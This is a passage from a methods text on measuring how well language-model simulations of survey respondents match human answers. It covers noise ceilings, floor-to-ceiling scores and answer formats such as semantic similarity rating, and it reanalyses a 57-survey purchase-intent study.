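If retest agreement is 82%, then √(2 × 0.82 − 1) is 0.80, and the best possible accuracy lies between 82% and (1 + 0.80)/2, or 90%. It is 82% if 64% of people have fixed opinions and the other 36% answer at random, since half of the random answerers will match their earlier answer by chance. It is 90% if everyone gives their usual answer nine times out of ten. A simulation that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than the retest, but it may already be at the ceiling or have up to five points left to gain.

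Converse's mixture of fixed opinions and random answers is the least favourable case for a predictor. If all his voters had been equally consistent, a perfect model could have predicted their answers correctly about 77% of the time instead of 65%.

A third session would not narrow the range, because the chance that all three answers match depends on the same average as the chance that two match. Four sessions would help in principle, but not by much. With 82% agreement between two sessions, all four answers would match for 68.5% of people in the mixed population and 65.6% in the uniform one. Reporting both limits is usually more sensible than adding sessions.

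If people remember their earlier answers, the calculation can overstate the best possible accuracy. Suppose everyone has p = 0.9, but half of them repeat what they said last time. Retest agreement rises to 91%, and the formula puts the best accuracy between 91% and 95%, when it is really 90%.

With more than two options, the perfect predictor is still at least as accurate as the retest, and its accuracy is at most √a. This upper limit is slightly looser than the one for two options (0.906 compared with 0.90 when a is 0.82), but it holds for any number of options.

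Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea by simulation. They created two artificial annotators who labelled items with some randomness, trained a simple model on 1,000 of the labels, and checked it on 100 new items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.16 on average, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Because the two labels were equally common, these figures correspond to about 58% and 67.5% raw agreement. The formula puts the best possible accuracy between 58% and 70%, so the model was near the top of the range. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice.

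Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different standards, made them more consistent, and withheld from the model some of the information the annotators used. The model still scored above the agreement between annotators in a broad range of conditions, but fell below it when the withheld information mattered enough.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. Pairs of people gave exactly the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the people's majority score 67.9% of the time. The paper fairly concludes that a fifth person would be no more reliable than the judge, but the judge was not necessarily near the ceiling, because a majority score is less noisy than one person's score and therefore easier to match. The judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four people's scores. If we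 use the paper's kappa of 0.531 between pairs of people as a rough single-rater reliability, the ceiling for that correlation is about 0.90, and the judge reached about 77% of it.

### Placing a simulation between the floor and the ceiling

A ratio to the ceiling gives credit for what a trivial predictor could do. The floor-to-ceiling score removes that credit:

floor-to-ceiling score = (model − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

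The score is 0 for a simulation that is only as good as the simple predictor, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for a worse one than the simple predictor. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling.

On the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues asked twice, retest agreement was 79.5%, and the floor, which is the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer, was 59.3%. A simulation that was right 67.6% of the time would score 85% on normalised accuracy, which divides accuracy by retest agreement. But it would cover only 41% of the distance from the floor to retest agreement (8.3 points out of 20.2). Retest agreement is also not an upper limit, and the true ceiling could be as high as √0.795, or 89%, in which case the simulation would cover 28% of the distance. It would therefore achieve between 28% and 41% of the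 possible improvement over the floor.

Bafna and colleagues' Baltimore results include a floor that uses no language model. For each new question, they took the 2025 question with the most similar wording and used its results as the prediction. The table below shows that floor alongside ceilings calculated from their split-half correlations. Each row is a property they used to rank the new questions.

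| Property | Floor | Simulation | Ceiling | Simulation / ceiling | Floor-to-ceiling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
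| Variance of the answers | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.73 |

The simulation did equally well on average answers and racial differences when scored as a ratio to the ceiling. Its floor-to-ceiling score was lower for racial differences, because old questions already predicted a good part of them. The simulation did worse than the old questions at predicting which new questions would produce varied answers, which readers couldn't tell from the 0.32 alone.

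A weak floor inflates the score, as a low ceiling does. Word matching paired the questions about how often people walk, cycle, drive or take public transport with a 2025 question about religious attendance, so a sensible researcher guessing by hand might have set a higher floor. When the floor and ceiling are close together, a small error in either changes the score greatly. Researchers should choose the simple predictor before anyone sees the simulation's results.

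### Estimating the ceiling from one set of ratings

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling without splitting the sample. Cumlin's measure, ρ-Perfect, works from the variances directly:

ρ-Perfect = √((V − E) / V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings, which corresponds to S + N in the model at the start of this section. E estimates the noise. To calculate E, the researcher divides the variance of each item's individual ratings by that item's number of ratings, then averages the results over all items.

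This method handles items with different numbers of ratings. Suppose V is 0.25 and individual ratings of each item have a variance of 1. Half of the items have 5 ratings and half have 20, so their noise variances are 0.20 and 0.05, and E, the average of the two, is 0.125. The ceiling is √(0.125/0.25) = 0.71. Treating every item as having the average of 12.5 ratings would give 0.82 instead.

ρ-Perfect can be tested because its square should equal the correlation between two independent sets of ratings. Cumlin calculated ρ-Perfect from half of the raters in four datasets, including the two speech collections described earlier, and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves. The two values matched to two decimal places for the cleaner speech collection (0.80), films (0.73) and music (0.50). For the noisier speech collection, the estimate was somewhat low, at 0.26 against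 an actual 0.30. A common alternative, the intraclass correlation, assumes that every item has the same number of ratings. For the films, which had from 5 to 583 ratings each, it gave 0.90, although the halves correlated at 0.73.

Separate ceilings for different kinds of item help locate a model's weaknesses. Cumlin examined a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95, and 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. The lower ceiling explains part of the drop, but the model also fell from 92% of the ceiling to 56%, so it was worse at judging those recordings.

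Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (November 2026) studied such methods more generally in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. (Aude Maier, the first author, is not the Maier of the purchase-intent study.) They work on models that predict brain activity, where repeated recordings correspond to repeated surveys. They derived formulas for each method's error and checked them on artificial data with a known ceiling and on three sets of brain recordings. For averaged data, they compared the split-half method, using the Spearman-Brown correction, with a variance method that matches ρ-Perfect when every item has the same number of ratings.

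Both methods worked well when the repetitions took place under identical conditions. They went wrong in three situations:

- If the repetitions come from different people whose stable responses differ, both methods put the ceiling too low. The error shrinks as the number of people grows.
- If there are few items and little real difference between them, both methods tend to put the ceiling too high. Chance then often produces a negative number under the square root, which the methods replace with zero, while overestimates stay in the average.
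- If the repetitions share some noise, every method puts the ceiling too high, because shared noise looks like a stable value. In a survey, a heatwave during the fieldwork could raise everyone's ratings of cold drinks.

Whether differences between people make a survey's ceiling too low depends on whom the simulation is meant to predict. The four toothpaste raters in the previous section had split-half correlations of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.36. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues recommend applying the Spearman-Brown formula to each correlation, averaging the results and then taking the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.80. This ceiling suits a simulation of toothpaste buyers in general, which has no information about the tastes of the particular four people who take part. But a simulation built from interviews with those four people could reflect their tastes. Their average ratings correlated at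 0.93 with their own averages two weeks later, so its ceiling is √0.93, or 0.96. If it scored 0.80, it would look perfect against the split-half ceiling but would have reached only 83% of its actual ceiling.

A ceiling estimated from few items can, by chance alone, make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose the true correlation between two human samples is 0.64. With 20 products, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.28 and 0.84. A simulation with an observed correlation of 0.56 would then get a corrected correlation of 1.07 at the low end of that range and 0.61 at the high end. With 100 products, the corrected correlation would range only from 0.65 to 0.79.

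Bafna and colleagues ranked 22 questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals, but could estimate the reliability of that ranking only imprecisely. The median correlation between two halves of the sample was 0.35, and 95% of the 1,000 random splits gave values from 0.05 to 0.60. A version of their simulation trained on 2024 survey data correlated at 0.47 with a half-sample, which is higher than the median correlation between halves. Its corrected correlation is 0.79 using the median, 0.61 using the top of the range, and 2.1 using the bottom, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

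The simulation's observed correlation is also uncertain, and it depends on the same items as the ceiling. A researcher can account for both by drawing a few thousand new sets of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the observed correlation, the ceiling and their ratio for each new set. The spread of the ratios gives an interval for the final score.

Resampling does not correct for a method that systematically underestimates the ceiling. In that case, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the corrected one, capped at 1. For example, if a simulation scores 0.56 and the true ceiling lies between 0.80 and 1, the corrected correlation lies between 0.56 and 0.70.

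## Asking the model for a number, a written answer or a set of probabilities

The same model, given the same persona prompt and product, can score well or badly depending on how the researcher asks for the answer. The researcher can ask for a number, ask for a written answer and convert it into a number, or ask for the probability of each possible number.

### Four ways to ask about a toothpaste

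Take the earlier persona prompt about the woman in Ohio and the new toothpaste. The four formats differ in what comes next.

| Format | Instruction | Possible output | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "How likely are you to buy this? Reply with one number from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes)." | "4" | 4 |
| Follow-up rating | "How likely are you to buy this? Reply briefly." A second call then asks which number from 1 to 5 fits the reply. | "I'd probably try it if it were on offer." The second call returns "4". | 4 |
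| Semantic similarity rating (SSR) | "How likely are you to buy this? Reply briefly." | "I'd probably try it if it were on offer." | Five probabilities, calculated from the text |
| Probability prompt | "Estimate the probability that this person would choose each number from 1 to 5." | "0.03, 0.10, 0.25, 0.42, 0.20" | The five probabilities |

Asking the model directly for a number is the cheapest method, but models tend to give the safest answer. In tests by Maier and colleagues, most direct ratings were 3 on a five-point scale.

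For follow-up ratings, Maier and colleagues called the same model twice. In the second call, they told it to act as an expert in Likert ratings and gave examples of statements that deserve each number. Without the examples, the ratings bunched together as direct ratings do. The second call should use the same scale and labels as the human survey, because *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a test of language models that score texts, found that changing the number of points on the scale moved 18.2% of texts into a different category.

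Probability prompts often include instructions about how uncertain to be. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) instructs GPT-5-mini to leave some probability for options near the most likely one, and to avoid 0 and 1 unless the persona rules out every other answer. Part of the spread in the output therefore comes from the instruction and would appear for any persona.

### SSR step by step

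Maier and colleagues designed SSR because a written answer rarely fits exactly one number. "I'd probably buy it" could be a 4 or a 5. SSR keeps that ambiguity by giving each number a probability.

1. The researcher writes five reference statements, one for each point of the scale. The statement for 1 might be "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it."
2. The simulated respondent answers the question in words.
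3. An embedding model turns the answer and each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity between the answer and each statement. For two embeddings a and b this is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
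5. The researcher subtracts the smallest of the five similarities from all five.
6. Dividing each result by their sum turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.
7. The researcher repeats the calculation with other sets of reference statements and averages the probabilities. Maier and colleagues used six sets.

If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and s(min) is the smallest, steps 5 and 6 give the probability of scale point r as

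p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) / sum of (s(k) − s(min)) over all five points k

Here is the calculation for one answer and one set of statements:

| Scale point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| After subtracting 0.52 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.41 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The mean is 4.0. Some market researchers also report the combined share of 4s and 5s, which is 0.73 here. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) calculates both figures from SSR in a test of sunscreen ideas.

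The subtraction is necessary because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. "Very likely to buy" and "very unlikely to buy" are both about buying, so their embeddings are close together. Without step 5, the five probabilities would range only from 0.17 to 0.23 and the mean would be 3.1, even though the answer was fairly positive.

Two optional parameters adjust the result. Epsilon is a small amount added to the least similar statement after the subtraction, so that its scale point gets some probability. Temperature, T, changes how concentrated the probabilities are: the researcher raises each one to the power 1/T and divides by the new sum. (It is separate from the temperature setting that controls randomness when a language model writes text.) Maier and colleagues left epsilon at 0 and T at 1. For the answer above, other values would give:

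| Epsilon | T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 4.0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 3.8 |

Both parameters change the mean as well as the spread. A researcher who tunes them to match human answers should therefore test the result on surveys not used in the tuning. The same applies to the reference statements, which Maier and colleagues adjusted by hand for the 57 surveys in their study.

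### What the calculation adds to the answers

When epsilon is 0, the scale point with the lowest similarity always gets a probability of exactly zero, because its similarity is subtracted from every point's. Averaging over several sets of statements removes the zero unless the same point has the lowest similarity in every set.

SSR also spreads answers out by itself. The probabilities in the example have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If 200 simulated respondents all wrote the same sentence, SSR would still assign 39% of the answers to 4, 34% to 5 and 20% to 3, which could look like a realistic survey. To measure how much the respondents really differ, the researcher can calculate each one's mean and then the variance of those means. The total variance of the panel's answers is that variance plus the average variance within a single respondent's probabilities, and SSR creates the second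 part.

Steps 5 and 6 also discard the size of the similarities. Values of 0.3052, 0.3055, 0.3060, 0.3068 and 0.3066 give exactly the same probabilities as the example, although the differences between them are a hundred times smaller. A reply that fits none of the statements, such as "I'd have to ask my dentist", can therefore produce a confident-looking rating. Researchers who keep the raw similarities can find and read such replies.

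### Does SSR put a text at the right point on the scale?

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion from text to number separately, using 69 written answers to survey questions in eight domains, including satisfaction, trust and purchase intent. Vera Pichardo had assigned each answer a correct rating from 1 to 5. Two language models rated the same texts for comparison, as in the second call of a follow-up rating.

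| Method | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| SSR with Voyage AI embeddings | 67% | 91% |
| SSR with OpenAI embeddings | 77% | 100% |
| GPT-4o as rater | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as rater | 87% | 100% |

The language models saw the survey question and SSR did not, but this does not explain their lead, because they did slightly better without the question, at 86% for GPT-4o and 90% for Claude. But the gap between the language models and the better version of SSR is only four to seven texts, and Vera Pichardo judged that another person might reasonably have rated about 14 of the 69 texts differently.

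Unlike the original, this version of SSR stretches the similarities to run from 0 to 1, applies an exponential function that favours the highest ones, and rounds the mean to a whole number. At the setting that worked best with the Voyage embeddings, the similarities in the toothpaste example would give probabilities of 0.68 for a 4 and 0.29 for a 5, instead of 0.39 and 0.34. The test is therefore better evidence about whether embeddings can identify the right part of the scale than about the probabilities the original method produces.

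The wording of the reference statements had a large effect. In a pilot with 17 texts, Vera Pichardo replaced formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor" with natural ones that began, for example, "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time". The share of exact matches rose from 53% to 82% with the best settings for each wording. A plausible explanation is that formal statements repeat the same phrases, which makes their embeddings hard to tell apart. The gain amounts to only five more correct ratings, but the change adds no expense. Adding the survey question to every statement lowered exact matches from 61% to 54% on the 69 texts, presumably because the shared words made the statements more alike.

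Statements that work for one subject may not work for another. SSR with Voyage embeddings was right for 88% of the purchase-intent texts and 33% of those about importance. The OpenAI embeddings also reached only 33% on importance, which suggests that the statements caused the low accuracy. Each subject had only eight to ten texts, so these percentages are rough.

### Low error variance: false precision or accuracy?

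Simulated respondents write their own texts, so Vera Pichardo also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each meant to express a given rating. Claude, GPT-4o and SSR with the Voyage embeddings then rated the answers. The error is the assigned rating minus the intended one.

| Rater | Exactly right | Average error | Variance of errors | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
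| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SSR | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Vera Pichardo considers the low variance of the language models' errors a flaw. In this interpretation, the models' ratings are artificially precise, while the larger variance of SSR reflects real uncertainty about what the texts mean.

A simpler explanation is that the language models were more accurate. A perfect rater would have an error variance of zero. A rater that gave every text a 3 would have a large error variance, because the intended ratings ran from 1 to 5. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the average error, is 0.27 for Claude and 0.88 for SSR. False precision would mean expressing more certainty than the ratings deserve, but the language models returned whole numbers with no stated level of certainty.

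Vera Pichardo's concern could still be partly right. Language models may share a convention about what a 4 sounds like that people do not follow. If so, Claude and GPT-4o would agree with the intended ratings more than human readers would. The 69 texts in the first test are evidence against this, because people wrote them and the language models still did better than SSR, but only one person set the correct ratings. Asking several people to rate the 345 texts would test this much better.

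SSR did have the smaller average error, which matters when a company wants the average of many answers, because averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If errors are independent, the figures in the table imply that SSR's average becomes more accurate than Claude's from about 15 texts. For 200 texts, the typical error of the average would be about 0.10 for SSR and 0.23 for Claude.

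That advantage may not carry over to a real survey. SSR rated the low texts too high and the high texts too low, and these errors cancelled because the intended ratings covered the whole scale. They would not cancel in a survey where most people answer 4 or 5. Claude's average error varied too, from almost zero at the ends of the scale to −0.66 for texts meant as a 2. If a rater's error were the same for every product, it would not affect the products' ranking, and Claude's lower variance would then be more useful. On the 40 purchase-intent texts, though, SSR was exactly right more often than Claude (70% against 57%), so the overall result may not hold for the question SSR was designed for.

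### Single answers compared with probabilities

A single number leaves out part of what a model can predict. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description would answer 4 and the other 40% would answer 5. The best guess for each person is 4, so a model that always gives its best guess would answer 4 for everyone. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the group's split correctly, but they would not show which people answer 5.

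Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found this pattern in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark paper published in July. They gave four models the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS) and the multi-country World Values Survey (WVS). One prompt asked for a single answer and the other for a probability for each option. They compared the simulated and human distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They also checked how often the model's answer, or the option it gave the highest probability, matched the real person's answer. As a minimum baseline, they used a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics.

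The table shows the two models that returned valid output every time.

| Survey and model | Divergence, single answers | Divergence, probabilities | Accuracy, single answers | Accuracy, probabilities | Accuracy of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| GSS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| WVS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 24% | 28% | 39% |
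| WVS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.293 | 0.046 | 25% | 27% | 39% |

Asking for probabilities brought the simulated distributions four to seven times closer to the human ones, but predictions for individuals improved only slightly and never beat the lookup table. The probability prompt also changed the model's role from simulating a person to estimating how such a person would answer, which may explain some of the improvement.

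Smaller models often failed to return usable probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B produced invalid output for 57% of the GSS prompts and 85% of the WVS prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did for 40% of the WVS prompts. Many WVS questions have ten options, and Chen and colleagues limited each reply to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut some lists of probabilities short. If invalid replies count as wrong, Haiku's accuracy on the WVS falls from 27% to 16%, slightly below the 17% it reached with single answers. A score for probability prompts should therefore come with the share of invalid replies.

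*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of formats, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The questions came from four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany. Probability prompts gave good results for groups in every survey. In the three surveys about voting, restricting the model to one valid option worked best for predicting individuals. This format is a direct rating when the options are numbers. Having the model write an answer and then classify it worked nearly as well, but needed far more computing. The study did not include SSR.

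The fourth survey is the closest to a product test because its questions used five-point scales. In that survey, the model predicted individuals' answers best when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. Written answers with classification came second. Reasoning did not help in the other surveys, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) recommends prompts without reasoning when the aim is to reproduce the variety of human answers. It is therefore worth testing prompts with and without reasoning on each new survey.

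### Probabilities without a probability prompt

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. A researcher with access to these values can read off the probabilities of "1" to "5". This worked poorly for Ahnert and colleagues, although it sounds more objective than asking the model to state the probabilities. Part of the reason is that the result depends heavily on how the prompt presents the options. They changed the order and labels of the options and measured how well the resulting answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, the most common version of the method scored 0.27. Asking the model to state probabilities scored 0.60, and asking it for a single choice scored 0.74. Token probabilities and stated probabilities can also differ on which answer is the most likely. *Speak vs. Know* (2026)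 measures this conflict for opinion questions.

Another option is to ask for a single answer many times and count the results. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared this method with asking for probabilities, using the choice of a travel destination. Repeated choices fell on very few places, while one probability prompt returned 34 or 35. The two distributions diverged by more than 0.6 even at the higher of two randomness settings. Repeating a question to one persona therefore mostly shows the answer the model is most likely to give, but the wider distribution is not necessarily closer to what travellers would choose.

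Since September 2026, several companies have offered "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale and write no text. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 of them and 47 ordinary language models on their 68-question survey of Lithuanian employees. Averaged over the simulated employees, the decision models' probabilities diverged from the human distributions by 0.04 to 0.16. Rounding each simulated employee's expected rating to a whole number increased the divergence to between 0.22 and 0.41.

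Many analyses need one answer per person, but drawing it at random from the probabilities can make a person's answers to similar questions inconsistent. Suppose a model is uncertain whether an employee is enthusiastic and gives even odds of a 1 or a 5 on two nearly identical questions. Separate draws will produce one 1 and one 5 half the time, although a real employee would usually give similar answers to both. Random draws reduced the match with the human correlations between questions for all 14 decision models, and by more than half for seven. The same would happen with independent draws from SSR or probability prompts.

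Ordinary language models can avoid this problem by answering the whole questionnaire in one output, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. GPT-6 Luna has a text version and a decision version, which matched the human distributions about equally well. In matching the human pattern of correlations between questions, the text version scored 0.57 and the decision version 0.34. The versions also differed in their prompts and settings, so the output format may not explain the whole gap.

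The choice of conversion can change a model's ranking. Jev 1.13, the best decision model, would rank 27th among the 47 language models if its answers were taken as rounded averages, and 5th if they were taken as the most probable option. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend choosing one conversion before calculating any scores.

### When to use each format

**Direct rating** suits a study that needs one best guess per person, or answers to many related questions in a single output. It is also the natural baseline for the other formats because it costs the least to run and its answers need no conversion. Its main weakness is that the answers tend to vary too little.

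**Follow-up rating** suits researchers who want to know the reasons behind an answer and need an accurate rating of each text. The language models in Vera Pichardo's test rated individual texts more accurately than SSR did. The same model version should do all the rating, and human readers should check a sample of its ratings.

SSR also provides reasons, and its calculation gives the same result every time for the same text, reference statements and embedding model. It is most suitable for estimating averages and distributions on questions that already have tested reference statements, such as purchase intent. For a new question, the researcher has to write the statements and check them on texts that people have rated.

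**Probability prompts** are the best-supported way to estimate how a group's answers are distributed. They need one call and no reference statements, but the output includes no reasons unless the researcher asks for them, and small models may not follow the instructions.

A researcher can easily compare several formats on the same human data in a pilot. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for running questionnaires on language models, supports single choices, written answers that are classified afterward, and prompts that ask for probabilities. The researcher should choose the format on the pilot questions and score it on new ones, because the best format's lead in the pilot will be partly due to chance.

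## A worked case of 57 purchase-intent surveys

The study that introduced SSR also tested direct and follow-up ratings on the same human data, and its results table is detailed enough to check the main claim. Maier and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive released it in October 2025. The third version, dated 28 October, has the same results table as the second.

### The surveys and the simulated consumers

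Each of the 57 surveys tested one hypothetical personal care product on a separate group of 150 to 400 Americans. The surveys had 9,300 participants in total, an average of 163 each, so most groups must have been near the small end of that range. Participants saw a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rated their purchase intent from 1 to 5.

Maier and colleagues made one simulated consumer for each participant. The persona prompt gave the participant's age, gender and location where the survey had recorded them, and less often their income or ethnicity. The researchers then gave the model the same slide and question that the participant had seen, and collected two answers per persona.

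Maier and colleagues tried several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash because these gave the most consistent responses. *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, hugobowne's write-up of a talk by co-author Thomas Wiecki, suggests that current models should score higher. That may be true, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 were newer than the two models they kept.

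Each run received two scores. Correlation attainment measures how well the simulation ranks the products by average purchase intent, relative to how well one half of the human participants predicts the other half's ranking. Distributional similarity measures how closely the simulated answers to a single survey match the human answers. It equals one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

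Suppose that 3%, 6%, 18%, 34% and 39% of people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives an average of 4.0. Then 27% of people answer 3 or lower. A simulation that always answers 3 has 100% of its answers in that range, so the gap is 73 percentage points and the similarity is 0.27. When GPT-4o saw the slides as images, its direct ratings were almost all 3s, and their average similarity was 0.26.

### Results by answer format

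The table gives the main runs, which all included demographic details in the prompt and used the lower of two randomness settings. The SSR figures are averages over six sets of reference statements. In the text-only runs, the model read the product description without seeing the slide.

| Model and stimulus | Attainment: direct | Attainment: follow-up | Attainment: SSR | Similarity: direct | Similarity: follow-up | Similarity: SSR |
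|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 81.7% | 84.7% | 90.2% | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 89.6% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 80.2% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 67.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

SSR had the best distributional similarity in all four rows, which is strong evidence for using it to estimate how a group's answers spread over the scale.

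The evidence that SSR ranks products better is much weaker. It had the highest attainment in only one row. With text alone, GPT-4o's direct ratings reached about 90%, compared with about 83% for SSR, so the cheapest format ranked the products as well as the SSR run behind the published 90%. Gemini's follow-up ratings scored slightly higher than SSR with both kinds of stimulus.

It is unclear why removing the image helped GPT-4o's direct ratings, but the ratings varied more between products without it. The standard deviation of the simulated averages was 0.11 with images and 0.45 with text, although the overall average stayed just below 3. With images, nearly every answer was a 3, and the ranking depended on occasional 2s and 4s. Even such small differences can produce a high correlation if they follow the human ones.

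Maier and colleagues tried to improve the direct ratings by instructing the models to use the top of the scale. The distributions became slightly more realistic, but the rankings got worse. A company that only needs to choose the best few of fifty ideas might therefore do better with the original ratings, even though they cluster unrealistically around 3.

The paper calls the loss from using text alone mild for most experiments, which understates it. With Gemini, attainment fell by about 18 points for both SSR and follow-up ratings. With GPT-4o, it fell by about 15 points for follow-up ratings.

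### Nobody answered twice

The abstract reports that SSR achieves 90% of human test-retest reliability, although none of the 9,300 participants answered twice. Maier and colleagues instead split each survey's participants at random into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products, and did this 2,000 times. They also correlated one human half with an equally large random sample of simulated consumers. Attainment is the average of the second correlation divided by the average of the first.

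Asking the same people again would probably have given a higher human figure, as it did for the four toothpaste raters. The simulation would therefore probably score below 90% against the test-retest reliability named in the abstract.

Some reports changed the study's meaning further. PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* told marketers that models could replicate purchase decisions with 90% accuracy. The 90% figure measures attainment, not the share of correct answers, and a simulation could rank the products well while being wrong about most individuals. Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* kept the paper's wording and quoted co-author Nina Rismal, who limited the claim to specific conditions and well-defined contexts.

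### Recalculating the 90%

hugobowne describes the split-half correlation as the maximum that any method could reach. It isn't, because a perfect predictor can reach the square root of that correlation. How much difference this makes depends on the correlation between the halves, which the results table omits but which two of its figures imply.

For GPT-4o with images and SSR, attainment is 0.902 and the correlation with the full human sample is 0.724. Calculating the missing correlation from these figures requires an adjustment for sample size, because the 0.724 comes from whole surveys and the 0.902 from halves. Dividing 0.724 by 0.902 without that adjustment gives 0.80.

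Call the correlation between two human halves r, and the simulation's correlation with the stable average ratings c. The formulas for noisy averages then give two equations:

attainment = c / √r = 0.902

full-sample correlation = c × √(2r / (1 + r)) = 0.724

The solution is r = 0.75 and c = 0.78. A perfect simulation would have an attainment of 1/√0.75, or 115%, and the actual simulation reached 0.902/1.15, or about 78% of the true ceiling.

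This is an inference from published figures. It assumes that the noise in the human averages is unrelated to the simulated averages and that using half as many simulated consumers makes little difference to the ranking. It also treats every survey as if it had the average number of participants. The other runs with demographic details support the result, since the same equations give an r between about 0.74 and 0.78 for all of them.

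The main text of the paper gives the standard deviation of the human averages as 0.1, but the appendix gives it as 0.2, which is probably right. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point, the average of 163 people varies by about 0.08 through chance alone. With a total standard deviation of 0.1, more than half of the variance would be noise, and even a perfect simulation would be expected to correlate with the surveys at only about 0.62, below the 0.724 that the simulation achieved. With 0.2, the reliability of a whole survey would be 0.85, very close to the 0.86 that the equations imply.

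### How many people is the simulation worth?

The same figures can be used to calculate an equivalent human sample size, which is the number of people whose average ratings would rank the products as well as the simulation does. Half a survey has about 82 participants and a reliability of 0.75. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single person's answer has a reliability of about 0.035, because most of the variation in purchase intent is between people rather than between products. To correlate at 0.78 with the stable averages, a panel needs about 43 people per product.

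The last column of the next table shows the chance of putting two randomly chosen products in the right order, assuming the averages are roughly normally distributed.

| Predictor | Correlation with stable averages | Attainment | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, or about 43 people per product | 0.78 | 90% | 79% |
| Half a survey, about 82 people | 0.87 | 100% | 83% |
| A whole survey, about 163 people | 0.93 | 107% | 88% |
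| Perfect simulation | 1.00 | 115% | 100% |

Attainment of 100% thus means matching another human panel of about 82 people. GPT-4o's result is impressive for a company that would otherwise pay for such a panel, because the model got only four fewer pairs right in every hundred than 82 real people per product. A second survey of the full size would correlate with the first at about 0.86, and the simulation's correlation of 0.724 is 84% of that.

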